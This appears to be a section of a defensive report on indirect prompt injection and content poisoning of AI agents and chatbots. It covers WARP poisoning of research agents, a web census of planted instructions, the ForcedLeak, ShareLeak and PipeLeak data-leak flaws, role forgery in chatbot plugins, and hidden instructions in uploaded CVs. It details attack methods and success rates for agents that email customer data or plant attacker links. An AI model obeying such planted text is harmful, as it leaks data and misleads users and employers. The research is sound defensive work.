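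Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions in 11 topic clusters through three open-source agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. All three drew on Google results and used GPT-4o-mini to write the reports. The clusters included cancelling Comcast's Xfinity service, finding brunch in Detroit, and choosing antivirus software, cryptocurrency or a dating app. The team picked topics where people value community advice and where manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't represent web questions in general.

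| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 |
| Share of retrieved pages that were user-generated | 16.7% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| User-generated pages retrieved for two or more questions in a cluster | 54 | 163 | 40 |

Reddit supplied between 54% and 71% of each agent's user-generated pages. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, but the number of recurring pages varied widely by topic. STORM found 48 recurring pages on cancelling Xfinity and only one on weight-loss supplements.

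The shares of 17% to 23% probably understate how much of this material strangers can write, because the researchers counted only eight large platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. Their list omits Comcast's customer forum and Yelp, which both appear as sources in the paper's sample reports.

### What a sentence in a search result can do

The researchers intercepted each agent's search results to avoid posting false text online. Their software added a planted passage to the text of a target page whenever an agent retrieved it. Each passage promoted an invented restaurant, product or service, so that any mention of the name in a report had to come from the attack.

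The main test added about 13 words to the snippet of one page per cluster, the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in clean runs. A second test repeated this with three pages. A third gave the agents full Reddit threads, typically around 1,000 words long, with about 130 words added at the end of each.

| Setting | Agent | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention in all runs |
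|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page, snippet | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Three pages, snippet | Co-STORM | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| | STORM | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| | OmniThink | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| Three pages, full thread | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| | STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| | OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

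The last three columns are linked by an identity:

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

For Co-STORM with one poisoned page, this gives 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307, or 30.7% of all runs. The formula holds because no report named the invented entity unless the agent had received the planted text. For a real product, it would need another term for reports that would have mentioned the product without the planted text.

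According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of generated reports cite the attacker's content, but in the detailed results that range is the mention rate among exposed runs only. Across all runs, one poisoned page put the invented name into 22% to 37% of reports.

Mentions can fall even when exposure rises. When Zhang and colleagues poisoned every result from the most frequent subreddit (a Reddit community) in each cluster, OmniThink's exposure rose to 86.4%, but its mentions fell to 20.0% of runs because the rate among exposed runs dropped to 23.1%. OmniThink selects passages by their similarity to each part of the report and often leaves out the planted one, whereas Co-STORM adds every snippet it retrieves to its store of evidence. Mentions also varied by subject. Exposed agents named an invented roadside-assistance firm in 45% to 100% of runs, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most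 30%. The researchers suspect that models are more likely to discount unknown coins.

Very short passages were less effective. In the Xfinity cluster, exposed Co-STORM runs mentioned the invented service 15% of the time when the planted text was 8 words long, 72% of the time at 13 words, and every time at 21 words.

The snippet tests favor the attacker because they always put the planted sentence in the snippet. A real snippet is only about 25 words long, and someone who adds a comment to a long thread can't make Google excerpt that comment. The full-thread test doesn't assume the comment is excerpted, and it places the passage at the end, where an agent is most likely to cut it. It is therefore the better guide to what a single comment could do when an agent can read whole threads.

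The full-thread test used three pages, so it is fairer to compare its results with those for snippets on three pages. For every agent, the mention rate among exposed runs was 9 to 12 percentage points lower with full threads than with those snippets. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the full-thread results with those for one poisoned snippet, and find only a modest decline. The planted text still got through fairly often, considering that it made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of what the agents retrieved.

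The target pages also came from the agents' own search logs. An attacker could collect the same logs by running these open-source agents, but couldn't see a commercial agent's searches. The researchers also didn't test how long a planted comment would survive moderation or how quickly search engines would index it. Survival times vary widely. On Chinese Wikipedia, one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went unnoticed for over a decade, while a blatant advertisement in a closely watched subreddit might last minutes.

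### Supplements and the trade in AI recommendations

404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (June 2026) reported a complaint from the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about self-experimentation and supplements, that companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy were covertly spamming the community so that chatbots would pick up their posts. The moderators banned new standalone posts on both subjects and moved discussion into weekly threads, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026).

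Firms sell manipulation of AI search answers as a service, sometimes called "answer engine optimisation". 404 Media reports that bots, sock puppets (false identities run by one person) and paid human accounts are central to their work on Reddit. One company advertises "an army of agents" that publishes blog posts and Reddit posts in bulk. Another 404 Media article, *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, reports that Wikipedia editors have also noticed a flood of promotional content. These reports are good evidence that companies are trying to influence answers, but they don't show how often the posts change one.

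Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate the possible effect for supplements. They collected 460 questions from two years of Reddit posts asking whether to take a substance or whether it was safe, keeping only questions about compounds with little or no authoritative evidence. They then ran the questions through Co-STORM and planted a short testimonial for a nonexistent compound in a Reddit snippet.

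Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%), and 46 of its reports named the invented compound, which is 10% of all reports and 46.5% of those with exposure. The exposure rate is much lower than in most of the original clusters because, according to Zhang and colleagues, the questions are more varied. A mention is weaker than a recommendation, but it might still persuade a reader deciding what to inject if, as in the paper's example, it says that some users switched to the invented compound and got better results.

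The original questions on supplements gave an attacker almost nothing to poison, because they returned very few recurring user-generated pages. A search for "best supplements for weight loss" probably returns pages from health authorities and large publishers, while a question about one obscure peptide returns posts by people who have tried it. So an operator can't judge exposure from the subject alone.

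### Why the filters failed

The researchers first tried to detect planted text by its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a passage. Some older poisoning attacks used computer-optimised gibberish, which had high perplexity. WARP's passages are written by a language model and read smoothly. In a comparison of 300 poisoned and 300 clean snippets of similar length, the poisoned ones had lower perplexity on average. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore miss the planted passages and remove text from real users that contains typing errors.

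Reversing the filter so that it removes fluent text wouldn't help much. The best of the three detectors scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one poisoned and one clean snippet, it would mistake the clean one for the poisoned one about a third of the time.

On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, a finished poisoned report scored between 0.86 and 0.89 against the clean report for the same question. Clean reports on different questions from the same cluster scored 0.72 to 0.80 against one another. The poisoned report doesn't stand out because the attack changes only a sentence or two. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have given a stricter baseline, since agents vary from run to run. In practice, an operator wouldn't have a known clean report to compare with.

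An operator could ask a language model to judge each retrieved page for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11% if it covered only user-generated pages, and by 33% to 61% if it covered all pages, but they don't report how many planted passages it would catch.

Better detectors may still miss the false claims WARP plants, because the claims contain no out-of-place instruction for a filter to find. A delighted customer and a paid promoter can post the same sentence about a restaurant, so the text alone can't show which of them wrote it.

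### Gemini and OpenAI

Zhang and colleagues also put the 176 questions to two commercial products and counted the citations in their reports. The eight user-generated platforms accounted for 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 (0.4%). The researchers attacked neither product because they couldn't intercept searches on the companies' servers and considered it unethical to post false text on the live web.

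Gemini sometimes cites the same page for several related questions, which is the pattern WARP exploits. It cited 102 user-generated pages for at least two questions each in the same cluster, and it cited one video about cancelling Xfinity for 19 questions. An attack on Gemini is therefore plausible, but its success rate could be anything from negligible to higher than Co-STORM's.

OpenAI's 0.4% is encouraging but doesn't establish that its agent is safe, because an agent can use one page's content and cite another. The low figure might come from what the agent retrieves, how it selects sources or how it chooses citations, and an outside observer can't tell which. The tests used OpenAI's o4-mini version and a December 2025 preview of Gemini's agent, and the products may have changed since.

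### A census of planted instructions

WARP used false recommendations. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted instructions that people have already planted on real pages. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. The search covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a website).

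This produced 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials, news articles and code examples. The researchers reviewed all of them, partly in groups of near-identical cases, and confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

| Who placed the instruction | Instances | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
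| Outside contributors whose content the site publishes, such as job advertisers | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, through comments and similar interactions | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Users planted instructions on 81 of the 285 sites, or 28%, but accounted for only 1.8% of the instances. Their share of instances is low partly because an operator can put one instruction on thousands of pages by changing a template, while a commenter usually affects a single page.

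Most site operators were not trying to deceive users. To study motives more broadly, Khodayari and colleagues added prompt injections found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. They sorted the injections into overlapping categories. More than half (8,469) were meant to make the model produce useless output, such as random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors. Only 1,521 were meant to manipulate reputations, for example by promoting a product or demanding a positive review, and 13 were meant to extract secrets.

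A site owner who is angry about scraping can ruin an honest user's answer. If a page on descaling tells AI visitors to return random numbers and the assistant obeys, the user gets nonsense, even though the owner meant the instruction for scrapers.

About 87% of the instances were invisible to human visitors. Many were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. Others were in comments in the page's code, or in text the same colour as its background. The instructions also tended to last. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an instruction in that copy.

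### Page format and compliance

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models obey these instructions. They sampled 100 distinct instructions and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total. The formats were plain text with all code removed, HTML, the raw response with both HTML and headers, and a snapshot of the page's structure as a browser displayed it.

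| Format | Runs that followed the instruction | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models given plain text complied most often, with 8.0% of the instructions, while the other groups of models complied with 2.4% to 3.4% in the same format. The researchers' explanation is that stripping the code also removes the evidence that a sentence was hidden. HTML markup shows that an instruction sits in a comment or an invisible element, but in plain text the same words look like part of the article.

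The low compliance rates for HTML and raw responses partly reflect failed runs, because these formats are long and some models ran out of room before producing a usable summary. Excluding the failed runs raises HTML's rate only to about 1.4%, still well below plain text's. This correction may be too small, because small models failed most often and were also the most likely to obey injected instructions. The snapshot result is more convincing because it combines low compliance with few errors.

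The instruction may also have been missing from some formats. A header, for example, is part of the raw response but not the page's text, and a browser snapshot may leave out some of the page's hidden content. Some of the apparent resistance could therefore be lack of exposure to the instruction. Lia and Dipta avoided this confusion by recording whether their agents had seen the planted text.

The finding is awkward for operators because converting pages to plain text is a common and sensible way to save space. Operators could remove hidden elements before the conversion instead of keeping all the code. Warnings from the model are less dependable, since in six runs a model pointed out the malicious instruction and still followed it.

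Summarising one page is also a mild test. The study gave the models no tools and used instructions that were already online, many of them crude. Its rates are weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed after testing an instruction against a particular assistant.

### What a keyword search misses

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. A keyword search misses pages behind a login, as well as instructions in unexpected wording, disguised text, images and most languages other than English. A hostile site can also show the instruction only to AI agents it recognises, in which case Common Crawl's copy will look harmless.

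The census also misses false claims, which need not contain any of the 3,963 phrases. It therefore can't show whether WARP-style poisoning is rare or common, and its 1.8% figure for user interactions doesn't measure how many Reddit comments are paid promotion. To find false claims, researchers would have to check facts across the web, or at least identify coordinated accounts.

Google ran a similar search in 2026, also on Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Google looked for well-known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place, and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, advertising, and some helpful guidance from site owners on summarising their pages. One site tried to send AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading.

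In Google's scan, the malicious category covered instructions to steal data or destroy files. Detections in this category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The attempts were mostly unsophisticated, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google expects both their number and their quality to grow. The scan left out most social media, where Google says people have also observed injections.

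In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published ten prompt injections found on live web pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. One contained a payment link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and step-by-step directions for an agent with access to a user's money, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Neither Forcepoint's examples nor Google's scan shows that any agent followed the injected instructions.

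### Curated sources or open search

An operator could avoid most of these problems by not searching the web. Einarsson and colleagues measured what an operator might lose by doing so. Before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on reopening membership talks with the European Union, they tested Evrópuvefur, a publicly funded Icelandic service that answers questions about the EU. The system answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013, and once by searching the web. Five social-science students with a background in EU affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

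Reviewers judged that the model answered the question in 91.5% of evaluations when it used web search and 48.5% when it used the curated articles. The articles were more than a decade old and often had nothing on current events. When the model failed to answer from them, it included a disclaimer saying so in 87% of evaluations. Among answers that addressed the question, 87% of those based on the curated articles were publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of those based on web search.

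Reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 65 of the 187 web search answers they examined (35%). The rate for curated answers was 6%, but reviewers could flag a curated article only for being out of date, so the two rates aren't comparable. Reviewers objected mostly to partisan outlets, opinion pieces and second-hand reports, which appear on the web without anyone planting them for the assistant, so the 35% doesn't measure poisoning. It does show that a search-based system readily relies on sources an informed person would reject. Answers with flagged sources read about as well as the others and stayed on topic about as often, so a user would have had little warning.

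An operator who needs more than a small archive can search the web but block the riskiest sites. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM by removing all eight user-generated platforms from its search results. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still conclude that blocking degrades the reports, arguing that their automatic scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and are poor at detecting the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, especially for questions such as how to get through to Comcast's cancellation department, but they haven't demonstrated it. Based on the published numbers, blocking seems to do little harm to this one agent's reports.

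Blocking stops WARP on the eight platforms, but attackers can still use independent forums, review sites and pages on their own domains. Blocking also doesn't help with reviews that a shop copies into its own chatbot.

A less strict option is to tell the model which sites to prefer. The Icelandic service's instructions included a list of trusted domains, and Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions with and without it. Listed domains received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it. Even with the list, roughly four in five citations went elsewhere, although some of those sources may have been good. An operator who wants only approved domains has to enforce the list in the search software, where the model can't override it.

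The results of even a careful test of sources may not hold for long. In the system that the reviewers assessed, web search never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in 287 answers. The test of the trusted list used the same model, questions and search tool, but web search cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. That test ran a few days apart from the reviewed runs and required the model to return its citations in a fixed format. Einarsson and colleagues couldn't tell which difference had changed the sources.

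## Customer submissions and user uploads

A stranger who writes to a company's support desk can expect the message to be read, because the company invites such messages and pays people to answer them. When a support agent at the coffee company opens a new ticket and asks the staff assistant to summarise it, the ticket goes to the model no matter how badly it would rank in a search, whereas a poisoned web page reaches the model only if a search finds it.

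The retrieval factor of 0.1 in the worked example applied to old tickets, which the assistant searches to answer other customers' questions. For a ticket that an employee is handling today, the factor is close to 1, which raises the form's product from 0.0036 to about 0.036. The harm can also be greater, because the assistant reading the outsider's text has an employee's permissions and can often look up other customers' records and sometimes send email.

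Sales enquiries, job applications and bug reports work much the same way. Since 2025, security companies have shown in several commercial products how an attacker could use such a message to extract a company's customer data.

### ForcedLeak

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of customers and sales prospects. Its Web-to-Lead feature creates a form for a public website and saves each submission as a record of a possible customer, or lead. Conference attendees are among those who fill in these forms, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. Employees can ask about a lead using an AI agent built on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building such agents.

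On 28 July 2025 the security company Noma reported to Salesforce that a stranger could use the form to steal CRM data. In the attack, which Noma named ForcedLeak, the attacker submits a lead with instructions in one of its fields. Salesforce stores it like any other lead, and nothing happens until an employee asks the agent about it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* and the news site Salesforce Ben both describe this delay. The agent then reads the form text together with the employee's question, follows the planted instructions and sends CRM data to a web address the attacker controls.

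Noma's researchers first asked the agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered "orange", so they knew it would handle requests unrelated to sales. They then looked for a form field long enough to hold instructions and ruled out the first-name field, which holds only 40 characters.

Salesforce's content security policy, which lists the web addresses with which a page may exchange data, should have stopped the last step. The attacker's address would not normally be on the list, but one approved domain had expired, and anyone could buy it for $5 (The Hacker News, 2025). The same report gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 on the industry's standard scale (CVSS). That scale rates how easy an attack is to attempt and how much damage it would do, but does not measure how often it is attempted.

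By 8 September, Salesforce had recovered the expired domain and started to enforce a list of "Trusted URLs" for its agents, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Noma published its findings on 25 September. In *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, Paganini (2025) quotes Noma, which blamed weak context validation, an overly permissive model and a bypass of the content security policy. The fixes Salesforce announced address the bypass and make it harder for data to leave, but a stranger's text can still reach the agent, and the agent may still follow instructions in it.

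Companies were also advised to search their existing leads for unusual submissions. That is sensible because a planted lead can sit in the database for months before an employee asks about it.

ForcedLeak was a researchers' demonstration. SecurityWeek's article says only that thieves "could have" used the method, and the other reports use similar wording, although SecurityWeek's subheading reads as if thieves had already used it. Noma sells security for AI agents and had recently raised $100 million, so it had a commercial reason to make the flaw sound alarming, but Salesforce confirmed the report and released patches.

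### ShareLeak and PipeLeak

In April 2026 Capsule Security, another company in the same business, disclosed two similar flaws. One, ShareLeak, affected agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and connected to a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents. An outsider could write text in a comment field that imitated a system message, and the agent would treat it as the operator's instruction. The agent could then use its connected actions to email customer data to the attacker, according to CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data*.

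Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) gives ShareLeak a severity score of 7.5 and indicates that an attacker needed no account and no action by a user. (CVE numbers identify flaws listed in a public catalogue, which security teams use to track what they need to fix.) According to the news site Claw Times, Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. MITRE published the official record, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a week after the patch.

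PipeLeak affected Agentforce, and the attacker again entered text in a public lead form that required no login. The agent treated the text as a trusted prompt and could return lead records by email. Restricting the agent to trusted web addresses, as Salesforce had done after ForcedLeak, does not stop data from leaving by email. According to CSO, a security magazine, the two flaws could expose personal information, customer and lead records, business notes and workflow details.

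Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions, according to Claw Times, citing a VentureBeat report. The confirmation step is the more useful change because it applies to any planted instruction to send an email, but it depends on an employee reading the message before approving it.

Microsoft gave ShareLeak a CVE number. When Capsule disclosed PipeLeak, Salesforce had neither assigned it a CVE number nor published an advisory, although CSO reports that Capsule rated the flaw "critical". A security team that relies on the CVE catalogue would therefore have missed PipeLeak.

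Claw Times also claims that Microsoft's patch did not fully stop data from leaving, but Claw Times is a secondary source. CISO Whisperer describes both issues as addressed, and STAR Labs (2026), a security firm that tracks vulnerabilities, lists an official fix for ShareLeak. The claim needs better evidence, such as a test of the patched product.

An earlier demonstration gives some reason to doubt that patches of this kind last. In February 2025, the security company Zenity tested a Copilot Studio agent it had built to replicate a customer-service agent at the consulting firm McKinsey, which responded to any incoming email, according to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*. When Zenity's researchers sent the replica an email containing planted instructions, it replied with customer records. Office 365 IT Pros, which says it is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports, calls this one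 "sobering reading" in *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025).

Microsoft fixed that flaw within two months. In a Cloud Security Alliance article, Zenity's researchers say their tests suggested that the fix was mainly a classifier, a filter that recognises malicious prompts and had learned to block theirs. Capsule reported ShareLeak in the same product about seven months after the fix.

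### Were ShareLeak and PipeLeak exploited?

OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an incident database entry generated by a language model, describes the flaws as "exploited in practice", but the more reliable records don't support that claim. For ShareLeak, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency assessment that lists exploitation as "none". STAR Labs had also linked no public attack code to the flaw. In August 2026, its page showed an estimated 1.4% probability of exploitation within 30 days, but that number is a statistical forecast and doesn't come from observed attacks.

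PipeLeak has no CVE number, so it has no comparable record. The lack of reported attacks is also weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for ordinary malware. An agent that emails customer records is acting within its permissions, and a company may not notice unless it checks who received the messages.

### Seventeen chatbot plugins

Microsoft and Salesforce have security teams that can respond within weeks, whereas many small businesses rely on a third-party plugin to add a chatbot to their website. The plugin passes visitors' questions to a commercial language model. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 of these plugins, seven made for WordPress and ten that work on any site. The researchers found the plugins on 10,417 websites in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl and on 17,474 in April 2025. They checked 200 of the sites by hand and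 found a working chatbot on 125.

Fifteen of the plugins can scrape the website for text the chatbot can use in its answers. When the researchers tried them on a test site, all fifteen collected visitors' posts along with the owner's text. The scrapers mostly discard a page's structure and keep its visible words, so the description of a coffee machine and a stranger's review underneath it become one piece of text. If the manufacturer gives an interval of three months and the reviewer gives twelve, the model has no reliable way to tell that the two figures come from different people.

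Many plugins scrape the site again at intervals, so they pick up new reviews that nobody has approved for the chatbot. At least one copies the page a visitor is viewing straight into the model's context. A review in the stored knowledge base can affect later visitors who ask ordinary questions. The site owner would struggle to find the cause, because only two of the fifteen plugins show in their logs which text the chatbot retrieved.

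### The sample behind the 13% figure

Kaya and colleagues also checked how often real shops exposed their chatbots to customers' text. They randomly sampled 100 e-commerce sites with a working chatbot, all using the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots up to five questions, such as why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen answered with details from the reviews.

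This is the source of the paper's estimate that about 13% of e-commerce sites had exposed their chatbots. The estimate applies to shops that use one plugin, and because the sample was 100 shops, the true share among them could plausibly be from 8% to 21%. For a shop that displays reviews, the more relevant figure is 36% (13 of 36).

The count probably misses some exposed sites, because several chatbots that refused to discuss individual customers may still have received the reviews. The sample also provides little evidence about text from contact forms, support threads or guest posts. Exposure here means only that a customer's words reached the model. The researchers planted nothing on real sites, so the 13% isn't a rate of successful attacks.

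### Message roles

Commercial language models receive each message with a label called a role. The system role is for the operator's instructions, the user role for the visitor's messages, the assistant role for the model's own replies, and the tool role for outside material such as search results. Providers train their models to give system messages the most authority and tool messages the least, which is called the instruction hierarchy. The hierarchy works only if the software labels messages correctly. If a plugin puts a stranger's text in the system role, it presents that text to the model as the operator's instructions.

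Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 sites, let visitors forge these labels. The visitor's browser sends the whole conversation back with every new message, and the plugin doesn't check whether anyone has altered it. A visitor with some technical skill can therefore add a message that appears to come from the operator or the chatbot.

To measure the effect, Kaya and colleagues built a sales chatbot for a water bottle brand and tried to make it write computer code, a task unrelated to its job. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with ten runs for each combination of model, role and operator instructions. The loose instructions told the chatbot to act as a helpful sales agent, the hardened ones told it to refuse unrelated tasks, and the strictest also explicitly banned coding. The table shows the average share of runs in which the chatbot wrote the code.

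| Role of the attacker's message | Loose instructions | Hardened instructions | Coding banned by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| System (forged; five OpenAI models only) | 98% | 62% | 24% |
| Assistant (forged) | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| User (correctly labelled) | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The paper summarises the success rates as 25% to 100% when role boundaries are broken and 0% to 25% when they hold. The detailed averages show the effect more clearly. The top row covers only the five OpenAI models, because no others accepted extra system messages. On those five models, the correctly labelled request never succeeded, while changing the label raised the success rate to 98% under loose instructions.

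The attacker in this experiment is a visitor forging messages in their own chat, not someone planting a poisoned review. Free coding help costs the shop money but doesn't harm other customers. In a more worrying test, the researchers targeted a notification tool that let the chatbot post to the company's Slack, a workplace messaging service, when a visitor mentioned certain topics. The attacker tried to make it post a link of their choosing in a channel that the whole company reads.

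Even when user messages were correctly labelled, this worked in 37% to 38% of runs, and stricter operator instructions made no difference. The three Gemini models complied in every run, while OpenAI's models complied in at most 2%. An employee who sees the link in Slack would have little reason to suspect that a customer put it there.

### A planted review

A separate experiment tested an attack that a reviewer could carry out. The attacker posts a comment on a product page that tells the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and show the results. The comment begins with the product's name so that the system will retrieve it, the same trick PoisonedRAG uses. A customer then asks about the product. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the chatbot ran the search and included the rival's links in its answer.

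They varied where the plugin put the retrieved text, and whether it wrapped the text in tags marking it as data. The rates below are averages over the models, again with ten runs for each combination.

| Where the retrieved text goes | Loose instructions, no tags | Hardened, no tags | Loose instructions, tags | Hardened, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the operator's system message | 41% | 35% | 39% | 30% |
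| Separate system message (OpenAI models only) | 38% | 24% | 8% | 2% |
| Assistant message | 15% | 10% | 18% | 21% |
| User message | 31% | 38% | 24% | 31% |
| Tool message | 13% | 6% | 9% | 9% |

On every model, the tool role, which exists for outside text, was the safest place tested, but 6% to 13% of attacks placed there still succeeded. A review may be retrieved for hundreds of customers, so an attack in it that succeeds only 9% of the time could still affect many of them.

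More capable models were sometimes easier to attack. When the operator's message included the review without tags, OpenAI's o4-mini obeyed it in nine or ten of ten runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 in seven to nine. The smaller GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku never did. Kaya and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow instructions more closely also follow those an attacker adds to the system message.

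Tags helped some models and possibly hurt others. With the review in a tool message, tags cut the average attack success rate for the OpenAI models from 6-12% to 0-4%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks succeeded in two to five of ten runs without tags and in six to eight with them. Ten runs are too few to establish that tags cause harm, but operators shouldn't assume that tags help without testing them on the model they use.

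These rates come from one attack text, which the researchers chose from five variants because it worked best in trials on some of the models. They were comparing the plugins' designs, not trying to build the strongest possible attack. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the differences between roles are more likely than the rates to apply to current models.

Real plugins mostly used the riskier arrangements. Of the fifteen that scraped visitors' text, seven put retrieved text in the system role, four in the assistant role, three in the user role and one in the tool role. The seven system-role plugins included the two most popular. Together they ran on roughly 12,900 of the 17,474 sites found in April 2025, about three quarters, although many of those sites may have had no customer text to expose.

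Kaya and colleagues told the affected developers about the forged messages in October 2024, and the maker of the most popular plugin fixed the problem by December. The maker of the second most popular one replied that some customers' workflows rely on modifying messages, and added a warning to its logs. The researchers also told both companies about the risk from reviews, but neither had acted on it by the time of the paper.

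The researchers also built a tool, UGCBuster, that finds the parts of a page where visitors write. It uses a language model to look for signs such as usernames, dates and ratings, so the site's owner can leave those parts out of the knowledge base. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right areas with one false alarm, at about five cents a page. It has to run before the scraper because it relies on the page structure that separates a review from the product description.

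### Three kinds of upload

The risk from an uploaded file depends on who wrote it and whose questions the system may answer from it.

| Upload | Who might have planted text | When the model reads it | Whose permissions the text can misuse | Who can be misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's own file, read only in their session | The user | Whenever the user asks about it | The user's, plus any extra ones the assistant has | The user, who wrote it |
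| Another person's file, uploaded in good faith | The file's author, or anyone who edited it | Whenever the user asks about it | Those of the user who trusted the file | The user and anyone who relies on the result |
| A file indexed for other users | The uploader or the file's author | Whenever anyone's question retrieves it | Each reader's in turn | Every reader |

Suppose a customer hides instructions in a document and uploads it to the coffee company's assistant. If only that customer's session can read the file, they gain little, because they could have typed the instructions into the chat, and any false claims in the file would mislead only them.

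This case becomes dangerous if the assistant can do things its user can't. If it can issue refunds, the customer may try to trigger one with instructions in the file, perhaps because the company filters chat messages more strictly than attachments. The operator also pays for the model, so an attacker may try to use it for unrelated work. Kaya and colleagues chose coding as their test task partly because criminals have hijacked cloud-based AI systems and resold access to them. Keeping uploads private protects other customers from such a file, but not the company.

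### Files that someone else wrote

When a recruiter uploads a candidate's CV or a referee asks an assistant to assess a manuscript, the document's author, not the uploader, has a motive to attack. The author could hide a request for a favourable verdict in white text or in type too small to read.

An author in this position has advantages over the other attackers in this report. They can be fairly sure that someone will ask for an assessment of the document, so they don't have to guess the question or outrank competing text. The assistant will often read the whole file. The user is also unlikely to notice the hidden line, because software that extracts text from a PDF normally keeps the words and discards their colour and size. Khodayari and colleagues saw a similar effect on web pages, where models followed hidden instructions more often in plain text than in HTML.

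People who submit documents under their own names also risk being identified if they hide instructions in them. A recruiter who finds a hidden instruction in a CV can reject the applicant, and a journal editor who finds one in a manuscript can question the author. This may deter some people, but only if someone is likely to check. The risk is lower with a sales form, where the sender can invent a name.

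The usual damage is a distorted judgement. If a company ranks 200 applicants by an AI score, an injected instruction that lifts one candidate into the top ten also pushes out an honest candidate, who never learns why. Restricting the assistant's tools doesn't prevent this, because the assistant can write a flattering assessment without them.

Hidden text is easier to find than a false claim. The operator can render each page as an image, read the visible words with text-recognition software and compare them with the text extracted from the PDF. An instruction that appears only in the extracted text deserves human review. This comparison won't catch an instruction in ordinary visible type, or a degree that the candidate never earned. Employers still have to check qualifications when an assistant summarises the CV.

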